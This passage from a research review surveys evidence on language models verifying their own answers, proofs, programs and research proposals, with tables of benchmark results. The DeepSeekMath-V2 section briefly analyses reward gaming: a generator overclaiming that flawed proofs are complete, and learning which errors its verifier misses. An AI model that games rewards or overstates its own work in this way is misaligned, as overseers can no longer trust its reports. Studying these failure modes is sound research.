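A positive gap means the verifier adds information. In the example with easy and hard problems, the strict verifier's gap is about 4.5 points.

Even a perfect verifier can add only one point to a model that is already 99% accurate. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement:

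relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

A rise from 60% to 80% on a question and a rise from 98% to 99% both count as 50%.

### Which models could filter their own answers

Song and colleagues measured both gaps in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model answered every question 128 times and then judged each answer once. The judging methods included taking the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and having it write its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

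On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had almost no ability to filter their own answers. Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion had zero or negative gaps under nearly every method, although they could solve some of the problems. The paper's heading "Small Models can not Self-improve" is a little too absolute. With the best cut-off for each method, the gaps for Qwen-2, in percentage points, were as follows:

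| Parameters | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning, then score | Keep only if all three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72 billion | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The absolute gap doesn't grow steadily with size in this table, partly because larger models have fewer wrong answers to remove. The relative gap did grow steadily with training compute, at least when models reasoned before giving a score. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap, and that this amount differs between model families.

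The subject also mattered. On 3,610 trivia questions, the Qwen-2 models had gaps below one point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can't check a fact it hasn't learned. *The Future of Facts* distinguishes candidates supplied by a user from those the model wrote itself, and its main tests use the first kind. This may explain why its finding that models could verify facts before they could produce them seems to conflict with the trivia result. A model presumably finds its own wrong answers harder to reject, because it already assigns them a high probability.

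Sudoku produced the opposite pattern. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of four-by-four grids, and filtering its answers raised this to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Checking a grid of 16 numbers is very simple, but it helps only if the model can do it. Song and colleagues suspect that training data contains many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked Sudoku.

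They also trained four Qwen-1.5 models, each on the answers of its own that it had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for the 7-billion and 72-billion models. Coverage over a large number of attempts also fell, possibly because the models had rejected rare correct answers and training then made them less likely to produce those answers.

### Verifying oneself and verifying others

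*When Does Verification Pay Off?* extended the comparison to 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including models trained to reason. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. The difference was greatest for the strongest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Better solvers judged solutions more accurately overall, but they were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

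Some of this difference probably comes from the solver's strength rather than its family. When a strong Qwen3 model verifies its own answers, the solver is also strong, but the model's cross-family average includes much weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and may make more obvious mistakes. A cleaner comparison would keep the solver fixed and vary the verifier.

The paper does offer separate evidence that similarity matters. For 108 cross-family pairs, it measured how alike the models' solutions were by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and the gain was smaller. The paper interprets this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but verifiers that simply re-solve the problem would show the same pattern if similar models make similar mistakes.

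These results appear to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that self-verification improves with training compute. The later paper hypothesizes that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check would catch few remaining errors. To test this, the researchers searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the older families that gained something from self-verification. Song and colleagues studied only older base models, which would explain why they didn't see the effect.

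The hypothesis is plausible, and it fits Tsui's finding that reasoning datasets contain many words that signal a correction. But a model can write "wait" without catching an error, and the four families differ in many other ways. A stronger test would prevent a reasoning model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check helps again.

The two papers also measure different quantities. In Song and colleagues' data, the relative gap grew, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. Verifier gain is absolute, so it has to shrink as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35 points on average, which left a verifier much less room to improve on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because training also raised the rate at which the Qwen models accepted their own wrong solutions. The remaining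 errors may have been subtler.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* separates the effect of a problem's difficulty from the effect of the answering model's strength. Fifteen models each answered every problem 64 times, and each then judged a sample of answers from all fifteen.

As problems got easier, verifiers accepted more of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no consistent trend. The paper's case studies suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and, on hard problems, reject right answers because their own solutions are wrong.

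The generator's strength mainly affected how wrong answers were judged. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the difference isn't due to strong models failing only on harder problems. Weak models' solutions tended to contradict themselves, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

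A change of that size can remove nearly all the benefit of verification. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 95% of its right answers. The verifier's gain is 22 points if it accepts 32% of the wrong answers, but 3 points if it accepts 83% of them.

Verification therefore helped weak and middling generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered their answers and by only 2.5 points afterwards. GPT-4o was a much better verifier than the small model Qwen2.5-7B when weak or middling generators answered problems of medium difficulty. On very hard problems, or with a strong generator, neither verifier added much. The paper concludes that bigger verifiers alone won't overcome these limits, which is a lot to infer from results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A verifier as far ahead of today's generators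 as GPT-4o was of Llama-3.1-8B might do much better.

### From a pool of attempts to a single answer

Filtering removes some wrong answers, but a user normally wants one answer, so the model must choose among its attempts. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

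Jain calculates that the model recovered 36% of its headroom. If headroom means the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage, a single attempt was right about 35% of the time, and self-selection raised accuracy by about 7 points. That gain is easy to miss when the result is described as a "cliff". Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

The study is too small to support its broader conclusions. Jain writes that the shortfall widens with ability because the stronger of the two models had the larger absolute shortfall, but two models can't establish a trend. Replacing the model's own judgement with that of a stronger model from another family raised accuracy by 3.5 points (a net change of three problems), and a weaker outside model lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). These results agree in direction with the finding by Song and colleagues that stronger verifiers add more,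 and they suggest that using a verifier from another family is not enough by itself.

The usual alternative to self-selection is majority voting, where a program picks the most common answer. The model does not have to judge its own answers, and the method works well when the wrong answers differ from one another and the right ones match. It fails when the most common answer is wrong. Jain found that majority voting did not help on the AIME problems.

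Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, describe a case in which self-verification did better than a majority vote. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt each problem 200 times and judge every attempt repeatedly, then averaged the verdicts. On one AIME problem, 124 attempts gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The average verdict was 0.36 for the answer 1 and 0.98 for 601, so self-verification selected 601.

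The improvement held across four sets of problems:

| Problems solved | One attempt | Majority of 200 | Self-verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench mathematics (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run because the method is so expensive to run. The AIME result, unlike the reasoning result, also rests on few problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the model chose correctly more often as the pool grew, even though a bigger pool contains more wrong answers that could fool the verifier. This held even when they counted only questions with at least one right answer in the pool. They think choosing gets easier because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a clearly written, rigorous solution, which is easier to recognise as right.

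Liu (2026) found nearly the reverse in *LLMs as a Jury*. Qwen3-235B attempted each problem 12 times, and Liu compared several ways of choosing from the same 12 attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Model scores its own attempts | Agreement among four models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
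| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

Self-scoring did worse than a majority vote on five benchmarks and was at most 0.1 points ahead on the other two. Liu concludes that a model can't judge its own outputs, but the contrast with Zhao and colleagues suggests a narrower conclusion. Zhao's model judged each attempt many times and compared the leading candidates directly, whereas Liu's only scored each attempt. Liu's figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are also far below Qwen3-235B's normal scores, so a problem with the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered them.

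The fourth column uses four models from different families. Each solves the problem without seeing the attempts, and the system picks an attempt that matches their most common answer. This did much better than self-scoring, though the other models help more by solving the problem than by judging the attempts. On AIME 2024, their most common answer was right 70% of the time, higher than the coverage of Qwen3-235B's 12 attempts.

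### Scores, ties and comparisons

Self-scoring can fail when a model gives too many attempts the same high mark. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a programming problem for which Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When it scored the solutions one at a time, it gave 12 of the 16 a perfect 10, and the one selected was too slow to pass the tests. When it compared solutions side by side, it preferred one with a faster method.

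Their system has the model score two solutions at once and holds a tournament, pairing solutions with similar records so that it spends most of its effort on close calls. If the model gives solutions *i* and *j* the scores *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the comparison gets the weight

*w*ᵢⱼ = max(|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / 9, τ),

where τ is a small minimum. A solution's final rating is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

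*μ*ᵢ = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ, where *v*ᵢⱼ is 1, ½ or 0.

A win by 9 to 2 therefore counts for much more than a win by 6 to 5.

With 16 attempts per problem, comparing pairs raised accuracy on one set of programming problems from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B. A tournament involves more judgements than scoring each solution once, so some of this gain could come from extra computation. Singh and colleagues checked by giving both methods a total of 64 calls to the model. Qwen3-4B then averaged about 33% on programming with single scores and 45% with pairs. Comparing pairs also helped with real software faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight repairs for each of 300 reported faults. Taking the first repair solved 26.3%, choosing by single scores 28.3%, and choosing by pairs 33.3%.

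Another way to break ties is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the verifier gives it. Suppose a verifier gives one attempt a 60% chance of 16 out of 20 and a 40% chance of 17, and gives another attempt a 52% chance of 16 and a 48% chance of 17. Recording only the most probable score gives both attempts 16, but the averages are 16.40 and 16.48, which breaks the tie. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used averages of this kind for Terminal-Bench, a test in which models complete tasks on a computer's command line. Ordinary scores had produced ties in 27% of comparisons on that test.

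Three changes slightly increased how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one. Using finer scores raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%, and averaging 16 judgements instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Judging three criteria separately and combining the results reached 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion. Other models had written the attempts, so this is not self-verification, but the same methods would work for a model's own attempts.

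Kwok and colleagues reached 86.5% on the full benchmark by selecting among attempts. They also report coverage of 98.9%, but that figure pools attempts from every system on the public leaderboard. The 12-point difference may therefore include problems where no candidate was correct, as well as problems where the method chose a wrong attempt over a correct one.

### Selecting programs with tests written by the model

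Majority voting doesn't work directly for programs, because two correct programs can look quite different. Instead, a model can write tests, each with an input and an expected output, and run its candidate programs on them. Running a test shows exactly whether a program produces the expected output, but the model also generated that output, so it may be wrong.

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *FEWER BITS, MORE TRIES*, studied this with small programming models. They selected programs with an existing method called CodeT. Simply counting passed tests would reward a program for passing faulty ones, so CodeT also looks for groups of programs that agree with one another and with a set of tests. Hidden tests then decided whether the chosen program was correct. For a compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

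| Benchmark | One attempt | Chosen from 50 by the model's own tests | Chosen from 50 by supplied tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark. They worked almost as well as the supplied tests on MBPP+ but fell 14 points short of them on BigCodeBench. The BigCodeBench comparison somewhat favours the supplied tests, because the researchers split one set of tests in two, using some to choose the program and the rest to grade it.

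Galanti and colleagues divide the remaining failures into three kinds:

- Generation failure: none of the candidate programs is correct.
- Test-discrimination failure: a correct program and a wrong one pass and fail exactly the same tests. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list may be wrong only when every number is negative, and the model may not have written a test with such a list.
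- Aggregation failure: the test results do distinguish the programs, but the selection method chooses the wrong one. This can happen when a faulty test demands a wrong output that only wrong programs give.

To measure these separately, they calculated *S*, the best accuracy that any method could achieve if it saw only which tests each program passed. The share of problems that the system gets wrong is then

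(1 − coverage) + (coverage − *S*) + (*S* − accuracy of the method),

with one term for each kind of failure, in the order above.

With 500 attempts per problem, aggregation failures accounted for 4.3 to 7.7 points across benchmarks, and test-discrimination failures for 5.4 to 18.6 points. BigCodeBench was affected most by tests that failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, the model wrote no correct program for 57% of the problems, so better tests could not have helped on those problems. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference between the two benchmarks, which need quite different remedies.

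The order in which a model writes code and tests also affects whether the tests catch faults. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation in which it had written the faulty program or in a new conversation where it was given only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

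Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently. All five models showed this difference. Asking the model to reason first, or to question its own tests afterwards, did not make up for having seen the code.

Tests that models wrote from the description alone caught more faults than tests written after seeing the code, even though they exercised the faulty behaviour less often in most comparisons. Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the difference, because models that had seen the code often wrote more tests, and both kinds of test ran nearly every line. The pattern suggests that tests written after seeing the code often reached the fault but listed the faulty output as the expected one, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs directly.

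Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. These faults were hard to catch because the researchers kept, for each problem, the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. The tests would probably catch a larger share of ordinary faults. Writing the tests in a new conversation only prevents the model from copying a mistake from the code. If the model misreads the task in the same way each time, its program will still pass its tests.

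## Checking proofs and research proposals

A model can't check a proof in ordinary prose by running it, as it could a program, and there is often no final answer to compare across attempts. If the task is to show that there are infinitely many primes, every attempt ends with that claim, whether or not the argument is valid. Majority voting and re-solving the problem therefore don't help much. The verifier has to read every step of the argument, because a single bad one makes the proof wrong.

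### Grading olympiad proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how well six models check proofs. They used three sets of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. Where the experts used a scale from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. Two verifiers were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four were smaller open models, GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. None of the six saw a reference solution.

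Average balanced accuracy ran from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low reasoning setting, a narrow range for models that differ so much in size.

The models differed more in how often they agreed with themselves. Naik and colleagues asked for each verdict three times and counted the proofs on which all three matched. By this measure the open models were up to 25 points behind. With its best prompt, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts on 76.8% of the proofs in one set. If every proof were equally uncertain, that would mean departing from its usual verdict about 8% of the time. More reasoning improved agreement for every model. (Agreement says nothing about accuracy by itself, since a verifier that rejects everything always agrees with itself.)

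The wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy on its high reasoning setting fell by 27.3 points under one of the three prompts, which required a strict evaluation of each step. That drop was more than twice the difference between the best and worst models. Under the strict prompt, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs but also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem in that step.

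The paper uses "false negative" for a verifier accepting a flawed proof, which this report calls a false acceptance. On average, the small models' false acceptance rates were 13.3 points higher than the commercial models'. Their false rejection rates were similar or lower, differing by only 1.1 points on average. So the small models did worse almost entirely because they missed more errors.

### Repeating the flaw or repairing it

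Naik and colleagues found two common failures in what the verifiers wrote about flawed proofs they accepted. In one, the verifier repeats the faulty reasoning and endorses it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted a proof that combined inequalities invalidly. In the other, the verifier supplies an argument missing from the proof and then credits the proof with it, as the same model did with an incomplete case analysis. GPT 6 Astra did much the same with the solution about Jeff's toy trucks. Answer confirmation bias can't explain such repairs when a problem asks only for a proof, because there is no answer to confirm.

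The researchers then looked for instructions that would prevent these failures. They took 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using the reference solution and marking scheme. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until it had twelve that together exposed all but three of the errors (the paper's introduction says all but five). The strictest prompt alone exposed 108.

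One of the twelve uses the model's habit of repairing proofs. It tells the model to fix the proof and to reject the original if it needed fixing.

Naik and colleagues conclude that small models already have most of the mathematical ability they need but don't use it reliably. The search supports this only in part. Claude Code tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and models decided both what each error was and whether the verifier had found it. The researchers inspected only 15 of the error descriptions. The standard was also generous, because an error counted as caught if at least one of twelve prompts caught it. If each prompt independently rejected 10% of correct proofs, at least one would reject 72% of them.

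A second search therefore aimed at balanced accuracy. It produced an ensemble of twelve calls to the model, with one general grading prompt run five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. One specialised prompt compares what the proof shows with what the problem asked, and another checks the conditions of every theorem the proof uses. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

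The ensemble helped every open model, including those it had not been tuned on. On the ProofBench set, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its three-way agreement from 76.8% to 92.0%. Running the best single prompt twelve times did not do as well, and combining all the instructions into one long prompt barely helped. The benefit seems to come from reading each proof several times and checking for something different each time.

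This is better evidence for the paper's claim than the first search, since the gains carried over to other models and sets of proofs. But it doesn't quite show that small models verify as well as large ones, because the small models got twelve calls per verdict and the commercial models got one. Even with the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of flawed proofs on the largest set, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 on high reasoning.

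### How many objections should sink a proof

The threshold of eight votes is a compromise between the two kinds of error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule and rejects a proof if the model reports a flaw in any one reading.

Suppose each reading of a proof has an independent 30% chance of catching a subtle error. In twelve readings, a majority will catch it only about 4% of the time, but at least one will catch it about 99% of the time. This would explain why majority voting barely improved proof verification in the tests. However, rejecting a proof after a single objection also rejects correct proofs. If each reading has an independent 3% chance of objecting to a correct proof, twelve readings will reject about 31% of correct proofs.

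Their best version limits the number of readings. The model checks the whole proof, then examines each half closely, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. On 1,000 olympiad proofs, this cut GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% (calculated from the other published scores) to 18%, but raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%. Balanced accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%.

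Some of those false rejections were not the model's mistakes. The researchers reviewed proofs that the human experts had marked as correct and the models had rejected, and sorted the models' objections:

| Verifier | Real, critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

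For the three stronger models, the oracle was wrong in about half of these cases or more. Huang, Tang and colleagues were reviewing their own method, which may have made them more receptive to the objections. But other mathematicians can confirm a critical error in a proof, and the paper prints several examples. The proofs come from IMO-GradingBench, which Naik and colleagues also used, so strong models' false rejection rates in that study are probably too high as well. Nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were unfounded, so a rule that trusts every objection suits strong verifiers much better than weak ones.

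### Training a model to assess its own proofs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed the problem of unfounded objections in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary prose and then assesses them. The work began with the observation that when the proof generator was asked to write and evaluate a proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof when somebody else pointed out the problems, but it didn't judge its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

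The training had three parts.

**The verifier.** The team collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, and had a model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a score. If the experts' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, its reward was

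*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that it kept to the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns the full reward even if none of the flaws it lists exist. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's reports, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. But those quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so the true improvement may be smaller.

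**The generator.** The generator writes a proof *Y* and then a self-assessment *Z*, which ends in its own score *s*′. The verifier's score for the proof, *s*, now takes the place of the experts'. The reward is

*R* = *R*_format · (0.76 · *R*_*Y* + 0.24 · *R*_*Z*),

where *R*_*Y* = *s* and *R*_*Z* = *R*_score(*s*′, *s*) · *R*_meta(*Z*). *R*_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and *R*_meta(*Z*) is the rating of the self-assessment. If that rating is 1, the possible outcomes include these:

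| Proof, according to the verifier | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete (1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed (0) | 1 | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem gets more reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. If it finds a flaw in its proof, it gets even more for fixing the flaw before answering, since most of the reward depends on the proof.

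The formula doesn't reward caution, though. Suppose the generator estimates a 60% chance that its proof is complete and a 40% chance that it is fatally flawed. Its average reward for the self-assessment is 0.144 if it claims a score of 1, 0.12 if it claims 0.5, and 0.096 if it claims 0. The best policy is to call the proof complete, even though that claim will be wrong 40% of the time. And "truthful" here means agreeing with the verifier, so the generator can also learn which errors the verifier misses.

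As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier read each new proof many times and the meta-verifier vote on every reported flaw. If the votes upheld enough of the most severe reports, the proof received their score as its label. If no reading found a genuine flaw, the team labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. It works like the rule of rejecting a proof on any objection, except that each objection has to pass a check. Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, just as checking a solution is argued to be easier than producing it.

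For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, which already comes to 4,096 assessments. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians graded the results:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
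| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam paper, where the best human score was 90. Expert graders, not the model, judged these results, and the same model wrote and checked all the proofs, so the results are strong evidence that training can produce useful self-verification. The problems it fully solved were also the ones whose proofs passed all 64 assessments, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

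The paper's other tests provide less evidence about this. On 31 olympiad problems, the proofs that the generator scored highest got much better grades than its average proof. But those grades came from the team's own verifier, and the team had trained the generator to predict that verifier's grades.

### What a formal checker settles

If 64 separate readings all judge a proof correct, an error is unlikely, but they can all miss the same one. Lean avoids this problem by checking every inference against fixed rules.

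Lean accepted Anthropic's 2026 proof that VP and VNP differ. This established that the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the 73,000 lines or whether any person had followed the argument. The false acceptance rate is zero unless Lean itself has a bug.

The remaining risk is that the formal theorem isn't the one people meant. The Riemann hypothesis shows how easily that could happen. It concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 1, this is the sum

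ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The hypothesis is that every zero of the extended function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If a translator wrote the statement in Lean using only the sum, and only for the numbers at which the sum is finite, "every zero has real part ½" would be true simply because the function has no zeros there. Lean would rightly accept a short proof of it, but that proof would have no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis.

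Catching such a mistake takes far less work than reading the proof. For VP and VNP, a reader would need to check the definitions of the two classes but could skip most of the other lines. The risk is fairly low for a famous problem, since many people know what the statement should be. It is higher when a model translates and proves a lemma that it invented and nobody else has written down.

Formal checking also can't assess proofs that nobody has translated into a formal language. Naik and colleagues note that the range and ambiguity of ordinary mathematical prose still make automatic translation difficult, and a failed translation doesn't mean the proof is wrong. On contest problems, formal and informal methods have given similar results. According to Shao and colleagues, Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six olympiad problems of 2025.

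### Research proposals

No checker can determine whether a piece of research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers think is better. The proposals were in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of a researcher outside the pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time, counting only preferences in which a researcher reported strong confidence. About a sixth of the disagreements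 had come from a researcher misreading a proposal.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues compared this researcher's preferences with the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with them. The scores agreed with the preferences 77% of the time.

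The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, but only 48% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of autonomous work. Each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real.

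Two biases explain part of the failure. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setting as its overall 60%, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

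The labels in this test are much less reliable than an answer key, because each is one person's opinion, and ten people from two research programmes may not represent the field. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that neither side had a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals, which does come to ten minutes each. Unlike the models, the researchers also had a colleague to argue with before they settled on their scores.

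Models do far better when they can see experimental results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computation, although the estimate is imprecise and the expert may have needed anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as much. The task also favours the model more than judging proposals does, because the model sees each result before choosing the next experiment and can recover from a bad idea, whereas a model comparing two proposals never finds out how either would have turned out.

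## Answers to rephrased questions

Researchers measure paraphrase consistency by asking a model the same question in several wordings and comparing its answers. The difficult part is making sure that the wordings all have the same meaning.

### Building a paraphrase test

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

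GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times. Some prompts included a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses or switching to the passive voice, and others specified a tone, such as formal or casual. A program then discarded near-copies. It divided the number of words a rewording shared with the original by the length of the shorter version, and kept the rewording only if the result was below 0.8.

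The remaining rewordings had to pass two checks that they kept the original meaning. GPT-4.1-mini had to confirm that the original and reworded questions asked for the same information, and a smaller model had to find that each implied the other. On GSM8K, about eight rewordings per question passed both checks.

Faghih and colleagues switched off random sampling so that only the wording would change the answers. Rounding can still change an answer even when the wording stays the same, and their measures don't include repeated runs of the original question, which would have shown how often that happened.

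Switching off sampling also hides how close the probabilities of two answers are. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, and gives the rest to a single wrong answer. The recorded answer changes from right to wrong, although the probabilities have barely changed. Repeating each wording many times with sampling switched on would distinguish this small shift from a complete reversal.

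### Four kinds of accuracy

Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each, counting the original:

| Question | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

If question *i* has *n*ᵢ wordings and the model gets *c*ᵢ of them right, its results are:

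- Original accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in the original wording: 2 of 3, or 67%.
- Average accuracy, the mean of *c*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ: 58%.
- Right at least once, the share of questions with *c*ᵢ ≥ 1: 3 of 3, or 100%.
- Right every time, the share with *c*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ: 1 of 3, or 33%.

Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the last two the reliability gap, which is 67 points here. Adding rewordings can widen this gap but not narrow it, so it is comparable only between models that answered the same rewordings.

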